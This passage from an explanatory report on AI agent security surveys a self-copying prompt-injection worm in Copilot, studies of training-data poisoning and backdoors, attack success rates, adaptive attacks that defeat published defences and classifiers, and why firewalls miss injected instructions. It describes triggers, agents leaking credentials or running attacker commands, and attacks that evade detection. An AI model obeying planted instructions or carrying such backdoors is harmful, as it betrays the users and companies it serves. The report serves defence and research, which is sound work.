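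Unlike a conventional network worm, this one can't spread by itself. It is copied only when somebody drafts or edits a document in Copilot with an infected file as a source. Måløy demonstrated it in coordination with Microsoft, not by attacking real companies. He mentions an earlier worm, Morris II, that spread through AI email assistants, and describes his own as among the first publicly demonstrated in a widely used office suite. Willison had often seen hidden white text before, but never any that copied itself.

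Måløy reported the problem on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it at the end of the month. A change to Copilot in early April stopped his original wording from working. The day he verified this, he got the attack to work again with a new task, which was to alter financial figures. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the attack on the even newer GPT-5.6. He published on 28 July, 144 days after his first report, while the attack still worked. He described how the attack spread but withheld its text.

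Microsoft told customers to be cautious with unfamiliar content and to review what Copilot produces, and said it blocks malicious instructions at several points. A reviewer would catch an obviously wrong figure but could easily miss a modest change to one number in a long report. Deleting the hidden text from an infected report would stop the report from spreading the instructions, but the altered figures would remain. A colleague could then copy those figures into a budget or presentation, spreading the error without Copilot.

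## Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant content in the text that a developer uses to train a model. The training software treats a planted page like any other and adjusts the model's weights to fit it. One page has very little effect, but if the same kind of text comes after a certain phrase in enough planted pages, the model can learn to produce that kind of text whenever it reads the phrase.

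### Backdoors and triggers

The trigger that activates a backdoor may be a strange string of characters or an ordinary file path. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so a developer's usual tests can miss the backdoor. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that a backdoor in an agent can affect planning, tool calls and memory as well as text, and can stay dormant until the agent reaches a particular stage of its work.

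Suppose the model behind the purchasing assistant had a backdoor that made it email supplier contracts to an outside address whenever it read a certain product name. If a supplier sent an honest invoice for that product, the assistant would leak the contracts. After an injection or a poisoned document, an investigator could find the attacker's text in the context window, but here they would find only a real product name, written by a supplier who knew nothing about the attack. Every other company using the model would have the same backdoor.

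Poisoned training data can also have an effect without a trigger, such as a general preference for one brand over another.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need to plant more documents to poison a larger model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models do require more poisoned documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

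The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this, they gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which rises as text becomes less predictable.

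A hundred poisoned documents were not enough for any of the four model sizes, but 250 worked for all of them. An increase in perplexity of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. According to Anthropic's account of the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 for the smallest model and by roughly 400 or more for the others. The larger models were therefore no harder to poison, although they were trained on up to 20 times as much clean text.

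The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of all training tokens, that is:

- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model

If an attacker needed to control 0.1% of the training data, they would have to plant about 7,100 documents of this length to poison the smallest model and about 155,000 to poison the largest, so bigger training sets would protect bigger models. They offer no such protection if the number of documents needed is nearly constant, and they also include more pages where an attacker could plant something.

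The pattern held in other tests. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller model sizes made little difference. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German, and another that made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For the second, they poisoned the later fine-tuning stage. Success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

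The study's largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading models, and the backdoor only made models write gibberish, a simple and mostly harmless behaviour. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety rules. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex form of data theft.

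### Backdoors that make an agent act

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a much more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so one fixed command would give the attacker lasting control over what the agent ran.

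The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The second was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths might already exist on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to plant anything after training. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the model's output contained the attacker's command.

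| Model size | File path: success per try | File path: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: success per try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize the 92.7% figure because, they argue, a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. On a single request, the attack succeeded about half the time.

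The file-path trigger also worked on paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries. They also did about as well as clean models on tests of general ability and of typing commands, so those tests alone would not have revealed the poisoning.

However, this attack needed far more text than the one in the 250-document study. Here, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents, or 100 million tokens. Hu and colleagues also trained a model with only 2,500 planted documents, which together were about as long as Souly and colleagues' 250. The rare string then worked at least once in 32 tries for just 1.4% of requests, based on a single training run. So the amount of poison needed may well depend on what the attacker wants the model to learn. The file-path trigger was much stronger than the rare string, but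 the researchers did not test it with fewer documents.

Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, and Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as severe in frontier models, though that is a long extrapolation from three small models. Results also varied a lot between training runs. With the file-path trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success over 32 tries ranged from 24% to 84%.

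An attacker can also target the later stage in which developers train a model on records of agents doing tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned a small number of these records and got agents to leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. The agents used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Four other models designed to screen for harmful behaviour and one method that examines a model's weights failed to detect or prevent the leaks.

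The attacker may not need access to the records. To save money, developers often have a strong agent perform tasks and then train a cheaper model on what it did. Boisvert and colleagues placed hidden instructions in the web pages and tool results that the strong agent read. The agent followed them, and its harmful actions became training examples for the cheaper model. The effect of an ordinary prompt injection ends with the session, but this one changed the cheaper model's weights. The manufacturer would run a similar risk if it trained a new purchasing assistant on records of the old one's work, because suppliers' emails influenced that work.

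In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and ready-made models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model survived post-training, which could in principle have erased it by changing the weights. The file-path trigger's success rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after a final stage that rewarded completed tasks.

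In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied the case of a company that builds a coding agent on a model its supplier has deliberately backdoored. Companies commonly build on other companies' models. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. The backdoor in the experiment made the agent upload a file of credentials when it read a certain comment in code.

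The backdoor worked every time in the models as supplied. After the company's own fine-tuning on clean examples, it worked 8% of the time in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in a 7-billion one and 7% in a 30-billion one. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing software problems then barely changed these rates, to 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so one point is one case. A supplier could also strengthen the backdoor to survive this training. With one such version, the 7-billion-parameter model still uploaded the credentials 76% of the time after both stages. But a supplier controls the whole model, and so has far more power than someone who posts text on the web.

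In other experiments, later training on clean data removed or weakened the effects of poisoning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that had switched off refusals in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data made a model with 1.3 billion parameters favour the chosen company 19 percentage points more often, but clean instruction training reduced the difference to less than 3 points.

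One plausible explanation is that later training removes behaviour it contradicts. Preference training that favours harmless answers contradicts a backdoor that unlocks harmful ones, whereas nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data would have taught the agent that a certain file path is *not* a reason to download a program. The larger models kept more of the poison's effect in Hu and colleagues' experiment but less of it in Graf and colleagues', so model size doesn't reliably predict how much of the effect survives.

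### Getting text into the training data

Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting their text into the training data, not producing enough of it. For example, an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could poison widely used training datasets at the time. Some large image datasets were lists of web addresses, and some of those sites' domain names had expired. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these names to control 0.01% of the images in either of two major datasets. The researchers also found that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia would copy each article for its public snapshots and make a false edit just before. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they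 studied, and six adopted a check that detects altered files.

Graf and colleagues made a newer estimate for a more ordinary route, comments on public web pages. They worked out the chance that an attempted comment would reach a training set in three steps:

1. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had a comment section.
2. When software extracted the text of those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived.
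3. Of the pages that still contained the comment, 5.5% passed the filters that remove unsuitable or low-quality text.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they think automated commenting software could reach.

They simulated the comments instead of posting them, so the estimate leaves out real websites' defences against bots. It also relies on one publicly available set of filters, and the leading developers may use stricter ones. The comparison with the 250-document study also favours the attacker, because the planted comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in that study averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed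 the kind of poison that produces gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about companies.

### Experiments and known cases

Experiments have shown that poisoned training data can make small models write gibberish, prefer a brand, answer requests they should refuse, leak user data and produce an attacker's commands. None of these experiments traced planted text from a public website into a leading model and then to a harmful act by an agent. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues added the poison to the training data themselves, and Graf and colleagues tested how poison gets into the data separately from how it affects models.

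No deployed agent is publicly known to have been subverted through poisoned training data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and no confirmed case appears to have been reported since. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who hope to make these systems useless. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded, because a backdoored model can pass the usual tests, and a company whose agent ran one strange command might never trace it to a page in the model's training data.

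## How often the attacks succeed

Most measurements of how often attacks succeed cover attacks through text that an agent reads while in use, rather than through its training data. Published success rates for indirect prompt injection range from zero to almost 100%, largely because the tests differ widely.

### What an attack success rate depends on

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. It depends on the model, the agent's task, how many tries the attacker gets, and whether the attacker can adapt to the defence.

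The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 varied with the task and the number of attempts. According to a February 2026 VentureBeat report on the model's system card, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

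Testers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan collected 85 records of real agents at work and replayed each one on the new model from the point where hostile text could enter. The attacker's goal had to be something the model could do in one turn, which excludes attacks that take several turns. The report advises caution in comparing models on this test, partly because Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker against Claude models. That training may make the test harder for Claude models than for others.

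Two published tests usually differ in several of these conditions at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference in their results. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) addresses this with a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that isolates individual variables and uses adaptive attacks.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a fraudulent email has a 0.5% chance of getting the purchasing assistant to pay the wrong account. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, the probability that at least one of 200 emails succeeds is:

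1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Attempts against the same agent are rarely independent, because an agent that ignores one email will probably ignore a similar one. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes success rates for one attempt and for 15 from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. The last column below applies the formula to the one-attempt rate to check how far off the formula is.

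| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because attacks fail every time in some scenarios and succeed within the first few attempts in others. Even so, fifteen attempts raised the success rate about tenfold for the two Claude models and more than sixfold for GPT-5.6 Sol.

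An attacker can also send one email to each of many companies. At a 0.5% success rate, emails to 10,000 similar assistants would succeed 50 times on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

The success rate also depends heavily on the model. Within 15 attempts, it was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in the main MemoryDojo experiments. These comparisons come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, although The Decoder attributes the underlying test to Gray Swan.

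### Planted instructions on the open web

An agent's risk also depends on how often it encounters hostile text. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a large public crawl from October 2025, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked the matches, since many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages, including some found through two services that scan internet-connected machines. In the crawl alone, about one address in 124,000 contained a planted instruction.

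Only 13 of the instructions were meant to extract secrets. The largest group, 8,469, was meant to make the model produce junk, such as a list of random numbers. Another 1,521 promoted a product, person or source, and thousands more were the protective notices and bot tests described earlier. Khodayari and colleagues classify the junk instructions as offensive, but site operators had placed most of the instructions in the survey on their own sites. Many of the junk instructions may therefore be mischief, or a protest against companies that copy web pages.

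The survey gives a minimum figure. The search relied on known phrases in text, so it could miss disguised instructions, instructions in other languages and instructions inside images. A site can also show hostile text only to AI agents and serve an innocent page to everyone else. Competent attackers have good reason to disguise their instructions and show them only to agents, so the survey is better at finding crude injections than careful ones.

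To test whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing those instructions. Each model received each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total.

| Format of the page | Model followed the planted instruction | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% (8.0% for small models) | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
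| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Most of the planted instructions were invisible to human visitors. Formats that keep a page's structure can show the model that an instruction was hidden, but conversion to plain text makes it look like an ordinary sentence. The rates in the last two rows are low partly because some pages were too long for some models' context windows, and a run that crashes isn't evidence that the model resisted the attack. The snapshot is better evidence that structure helps, because few of those runs crashed and the attack success rate was still much lower than for plain text.

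The closed models, such as GPT, followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs across the whole experiment, a model identified the instruction as an injection but still followed it.

These rates apply to fixed text that nobody had tuned to the models, in a task where the model could only write a summary. The experiment doesn't show how often a web page could get an agent to send an email or make a payment.

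### Reports of criminal use

Khodayari and colleagues report that Google found a 32% rise in malicious injections in web crawl data between November 2025 and February 2026. In July, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security vendor Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts found on the company's hosting platform in March that contained instructions meant to mislead its AI detection systems. In August, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

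Zscaler and Cloudflare sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about new threats. They are also well placed to see such attacks, and there is little reason to doubt that the hostile text exists. But finding hostile text on a website doesn't show that any agent followed it. The Grok and Bankr theft is stronger evidence of loss, although permissions mattered more in that case than the model's resistance to attack.

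### 720 attempts on Claude Code

In the best-known test of strong models, the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, against coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data. Anthropic commissioned the test but did not see the scenarios in advance. It published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions.

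| Models | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | Claude Code, without additional safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If each attempt had a probability p of success, all 720 would fail with probability (1 − p)⁷²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.4%, so that is the 95% upper bound. If the rate were higher, a test of this size would record at least one success more than 95% of the time.

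That calculation treats the 720 attempts as independent, but ten runs of the same scenario probably tend to end the same way. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 observations and the upper bound would be about 4%, so the right bound is somewhere between that and the original figure.

Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer models or to auto mode. It also used its own software to connect the agents to a browser, which left out any protections in the two companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had updated its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published, so the figure for Codex may already have been out of date.

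In the second row of the table, Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so this test provides very little evidence about how much protection auto mode adds.

Less than three weeks after Anthropic's post, Johann Rehberger published the attack on Claude Code that got the agent to run harmful code without obeying any planted instruction. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version worked in three of five runs, and two configurations of another version worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger cautioned that such small samples do not give a general success rate. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. But even 15% is far above the 0.4% result for 720 familiar attacks, so that result did not carry over to this unfamiliar one.

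### 6,000 emails to an assistant

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address and invited readers of the forum Hacker News to try to make it reveal a secret file. The assistant ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 and had 15 lines of security instructions. Irarrázaval counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days (*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, 2026). People posed as administrators, auditors and the assistant's future self. Willison puts the eventual total at about 6,000 attempts, none of which obtained the secret.

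Unlike Trajectory Labs' scenarios, these attacks were not selected in advance and came from many people with their own ideas. The result is good evidence that a strong model with clear instructions can withstand casual attackers, but weaker evidence about determined ones, because most people made only one attempt. They also learned little from failure, since the assistant didn't answer every email. Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once.

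The assistant also had unusually good warning of the attacks. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It started to skip messages that looked like attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Later senders were therefore attacking an agent that expected them, so it would be wrong to calculate an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate by treating the 6,000 emails as independent trials.

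Its job was also easier than the purchasing assistant's, because it could safely refuse any email that mentioned the secret, whereas the purchasing assistant has to act on the invoices it receives. An earlier public challenge, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), came closer to the purchasing assistant's situation. Participants tried to trigger unauthorized tool calls by an email assistant, adapting their emails to several defences.

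### System cards, competitions and vendors' benchmarks

Developers report low attack success rates for recent models, though not always zero. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios for agents that use a browser. Taken as 129 independent trials, this gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate. In OpenAI's October figures, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the second score is read as a failure rate of 2.87% per attempt, an attacker with 24 independent tries would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

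In a public competition that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and leading developers, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3% of attempts), and every model was successfully attacked at least once. The 3% is a rate per attempt, so it understates how often a contestant who kept trying could eventually succeed.

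Some benchmarks report much worse results. Cohen and Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, tested eight leading models as company agents in 147 hostile scenarios, and each model failed in most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider it tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Both benchmarks come from companies that sell protection for AI systems. A vendor can raise the failure rate by choosing difficult scenarios, just as a developer can lower it by choosing easier ones. Difficult scenarios are useful for finding weaknesses, but a model's failure rate on them doesn't estimate how often an ordinary company's agent will fail.

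*INFUSE* (2026), an academic benchmark with no commercial product behind it, also found a widespread problem. It combined 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and tested 19 models in 41,824 runs. A substantial fraction of the attacks changed what the agent did, and more capable models were not necessarily more resistant. The models also rarely refused explicitly, so a company can't count on its agent to report an attempted attack.

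### Attackers who adapt

Most benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker who fails can change the attack and try again. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the defending model's replies and changes its approach. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was 0% to 1%. A benchmark that stopped there would have missed the attacker's adapted attempts and made the defenders look almost perfect.

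The most thorough demonstration of this problem comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. Their automated attacks all worked in a loop. A program proposed attacks, scored the results, kept the most promising ones and used them to produce the next round. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Results of the automated attacks on the defences against prompt injection included:

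| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
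| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

With fixed attacks, the first two defences had allowed success rates as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's reported rate had been 2%. On a subset of the scenarios, the human participants collectively succeeded in every case, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

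Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust. Failed attacks are stronger evidence of robustness the harder the testers tried to break the defence. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* similarly says that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is.

These rates don't predict what would happen to a company's agent in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to test whether the defences could be broken at all, not how much it would cost. Some attacks also received the classifier's confidence score after each try, whereas someone who emails the purchasing assistant would normally see only whether the money arrived. But an attacker can often practise on a private copy of a widely sold product before contacting a victim.

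The experiments also date from 2025. They tested defences added to models of that time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, so they don't measure how well the leading models of late 2026 resist injection through their own training. Their main lesson for newer results is that a success rate near zero against fixed attacks doesn't show that a defence will hold, since most of these defences were reported to have such rates before they failed.

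### Whether the problem is largely solved

Some people at Anthropic think the problem is solved, at least for Claude Code. Willison quotes Cat Wu, who works on the product, as saying before the results came out that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar suggested that the post about auto mode should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The phrase refers to an agent that has private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Test results support this view. The newest Claude models resisted nearly everything in several tests by different groups, and each generation has done better than the last.

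Willison accepts that developers' training has made injection much harder, but wants more independent confirmation. In one of his examples, a software package's setup instructions tell the agent to run a malicious helper program. An agent has to follow setup instructions to do its work, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could reliably detect a malicious one. After the email challenge, he still advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

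OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Schneier says that prevention is "impossible in the general case", though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied on Schneier's blog that the paper cited for the impossibility claim concerns jailbreaks and doesn't prove anything about injection. The reader thought it plausible that current models will always confuse some sources, because they read everything as a single stream of text, but saw no reason why a different design would have to.

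The reader's objection is a good one. The tests show that today's systems still fail sometimes, and the single stream of text gives a plausible reason to expect more failures, but neither proves that every future system will have the same weakness. Still, the problem can't be called solved today, since Rehberger's attack worked on the same product and model within weeks of a perfect score.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Nicholas Carlini, a main contributor to *The Attacker Moves Second*, also contributed to Anthropic's post on auto mode. That post says auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

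Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable, which depends on how much harm one successful attack would do. Suppose the purchasing assistant receives 1,000 fraudulent invoices a year and each has a 0.2% chance of success, the one-attempt rate for Opus 5. It would pay two of them on average, and the $5,000 limit would keep the expected loss to at most $10,000. The manufacturer might accept that. It would have more reason to worry if the assistant could also send out the bank details of the manufacturer's customers, because one successful email could expose all of them irreversibly.

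## Why firewalls and password controls do not stop these attacks

Even the most resistant models occasionally follow planted text. A company might hope that its firewalls, passwords and malware scanners would stop the attacks its model misses. The argument that they won't has four premises:

1. Perimeter controls judge where traffic comes from, who is logged in, which protocol is in use and whether the data matches a known threat. They do not judge what a sentence will lead a model to do.
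2. The hostile text arrives through a channel that the company keeps open on purpose.
3. The agent acts with valid credentials.
4. By the properties that these controls check, the harmful action looks like normal work.

If all four conditions hold, the controls let the text in and later permit the action it causes. The table shows how the usual controls treat the fraudulent $3,200 invoice described earlier, which contains an instruction for whatever software processes it to pay a different bank account.

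| Control | What it deals with | What it finds here | An attack it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet filter | Addresses, protocol and direction | Ordinary mail for the company's mail server | A direct connection from outside to the payment database |
| Application firewall | Type of attachment, form of the commands | A PDF, sent in the normal way | An email with an executable program attached |
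| Encryption | Reading or altering mail in transit | An email that nobody has altered | Someone changing the account number on a real invoice in transit |
| Malware scanner | Harmful code and known signatures | A page of text | A PDF built to exploit a flaw in the software that opens it |
| Login check | The key presented to the payment system | The assistant's own key | A payment order from someone without a key |
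| Access permissions | Account, action and amount | An account that may pay up to $5,000 | A payment of $32,000 |
| Limit on outgoing connections | Destination | The company's usual payment system | A connection to an unknown server |

The thief gets the money even though every control works correctly. The manufacturer still needs all of these controls, because without them the thief would have easier methods.

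### What the controls judge

Some firewalls inspect content. Application firewalls check the form of what they receive, and a 2009 NIST bulletin mentions firewalls with content filtering and intrusion prevention. These features work because many conventional attacks have to take a particular form. A file that exploits a flaw in a PDF reader must contain the data that triggers the flaw, so a scanner has something definite to look for. But an attacker who wants a model to pay a different account can word the request in any way, and a real supplier that had changed banks would make much the same request.

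Checking where a message comes from can also fail, because an attacker can sometimes use a trusted address. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required an employee to click one link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, but Copilot could interpret text in the web address as an instruction. It would then search for data the employee was authorized to see and embed that data in outgoing requests. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* warns that phishing filters may have difficulty detecting such a link because it is on a Microsoft domain. The attack also relied on two ordinary web flaws. It was a research demonstration, and Microsoft has fixed the problem on its own servers.

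The first premise therefore holds for conventional controls, but not for a newer kind of filter that uses a language model to judge what a text means.

### Text that the company invites

The manufacturer can't close its purchasing mailbox to suppliers, and many companies invite text from strangers. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* summarizes a finding by the firm Capsule Security that attackers could use public forms to extract corporate data from agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. The official record of the Microsoft flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, states that the attacker did not have to log in.

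Claw Times, a minor outlet relaying reports by CSO Online and VentureBeat, describes how the Microsoft attack worked. The attacker typed text into an ordinary field, such as a comment box, and the software added it unfiltered to the agent's instructions. The agent then looked up customer data and emailed it to the attacker.

A company could limit its purchasing assistant to mail from known suppliers. The assistant would then never receive a stranger's invoice, but it would still receive one from a dishonest supplier or from a thief who had taken over a real supplier's email account.

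Firewalls and passwords do protect an agent from outsiders if it reads only what the company's own staff have written, because an outsider would have to break in before planting anything. An employee who logs in normally can still attempt a jailbreak.

### The confused deputy

When the assistant pays the thief, it uses a key that the manufacturer issued for paying suppliers. Engineers knew of this kind of failure long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a case from the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

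Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the one that held the company's billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

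Nobody had stolen a password, and the operating system had applied its rules correctly. Hardy points out that the compiler's code had also been correct when it was written, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, but no way to specify which to use for a particular file. A list of forbidden file names would have been a poor remedy, because it would have needed updating whenever a sensitive file was added to the directory.

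Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and also carries the permission to use it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing records could not hand over a capability for them. The compiler would hold its own capability for the statistics file and use it only for statistics.

The purchasing assistant has the same problem as the compiler. It takes the account number from a stranger's email and makes the payment on the manufacturer's authority. The payment system checks only the assistant's key, just as the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

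Six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a similar hypothetical attack in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews this access only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. Unlike the fraudulent invoice, this attack starts with a breach that better protection of the tool might have prevented, but the two cases are alike once the attacker can influence the agent.

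### Actions that look like normal work

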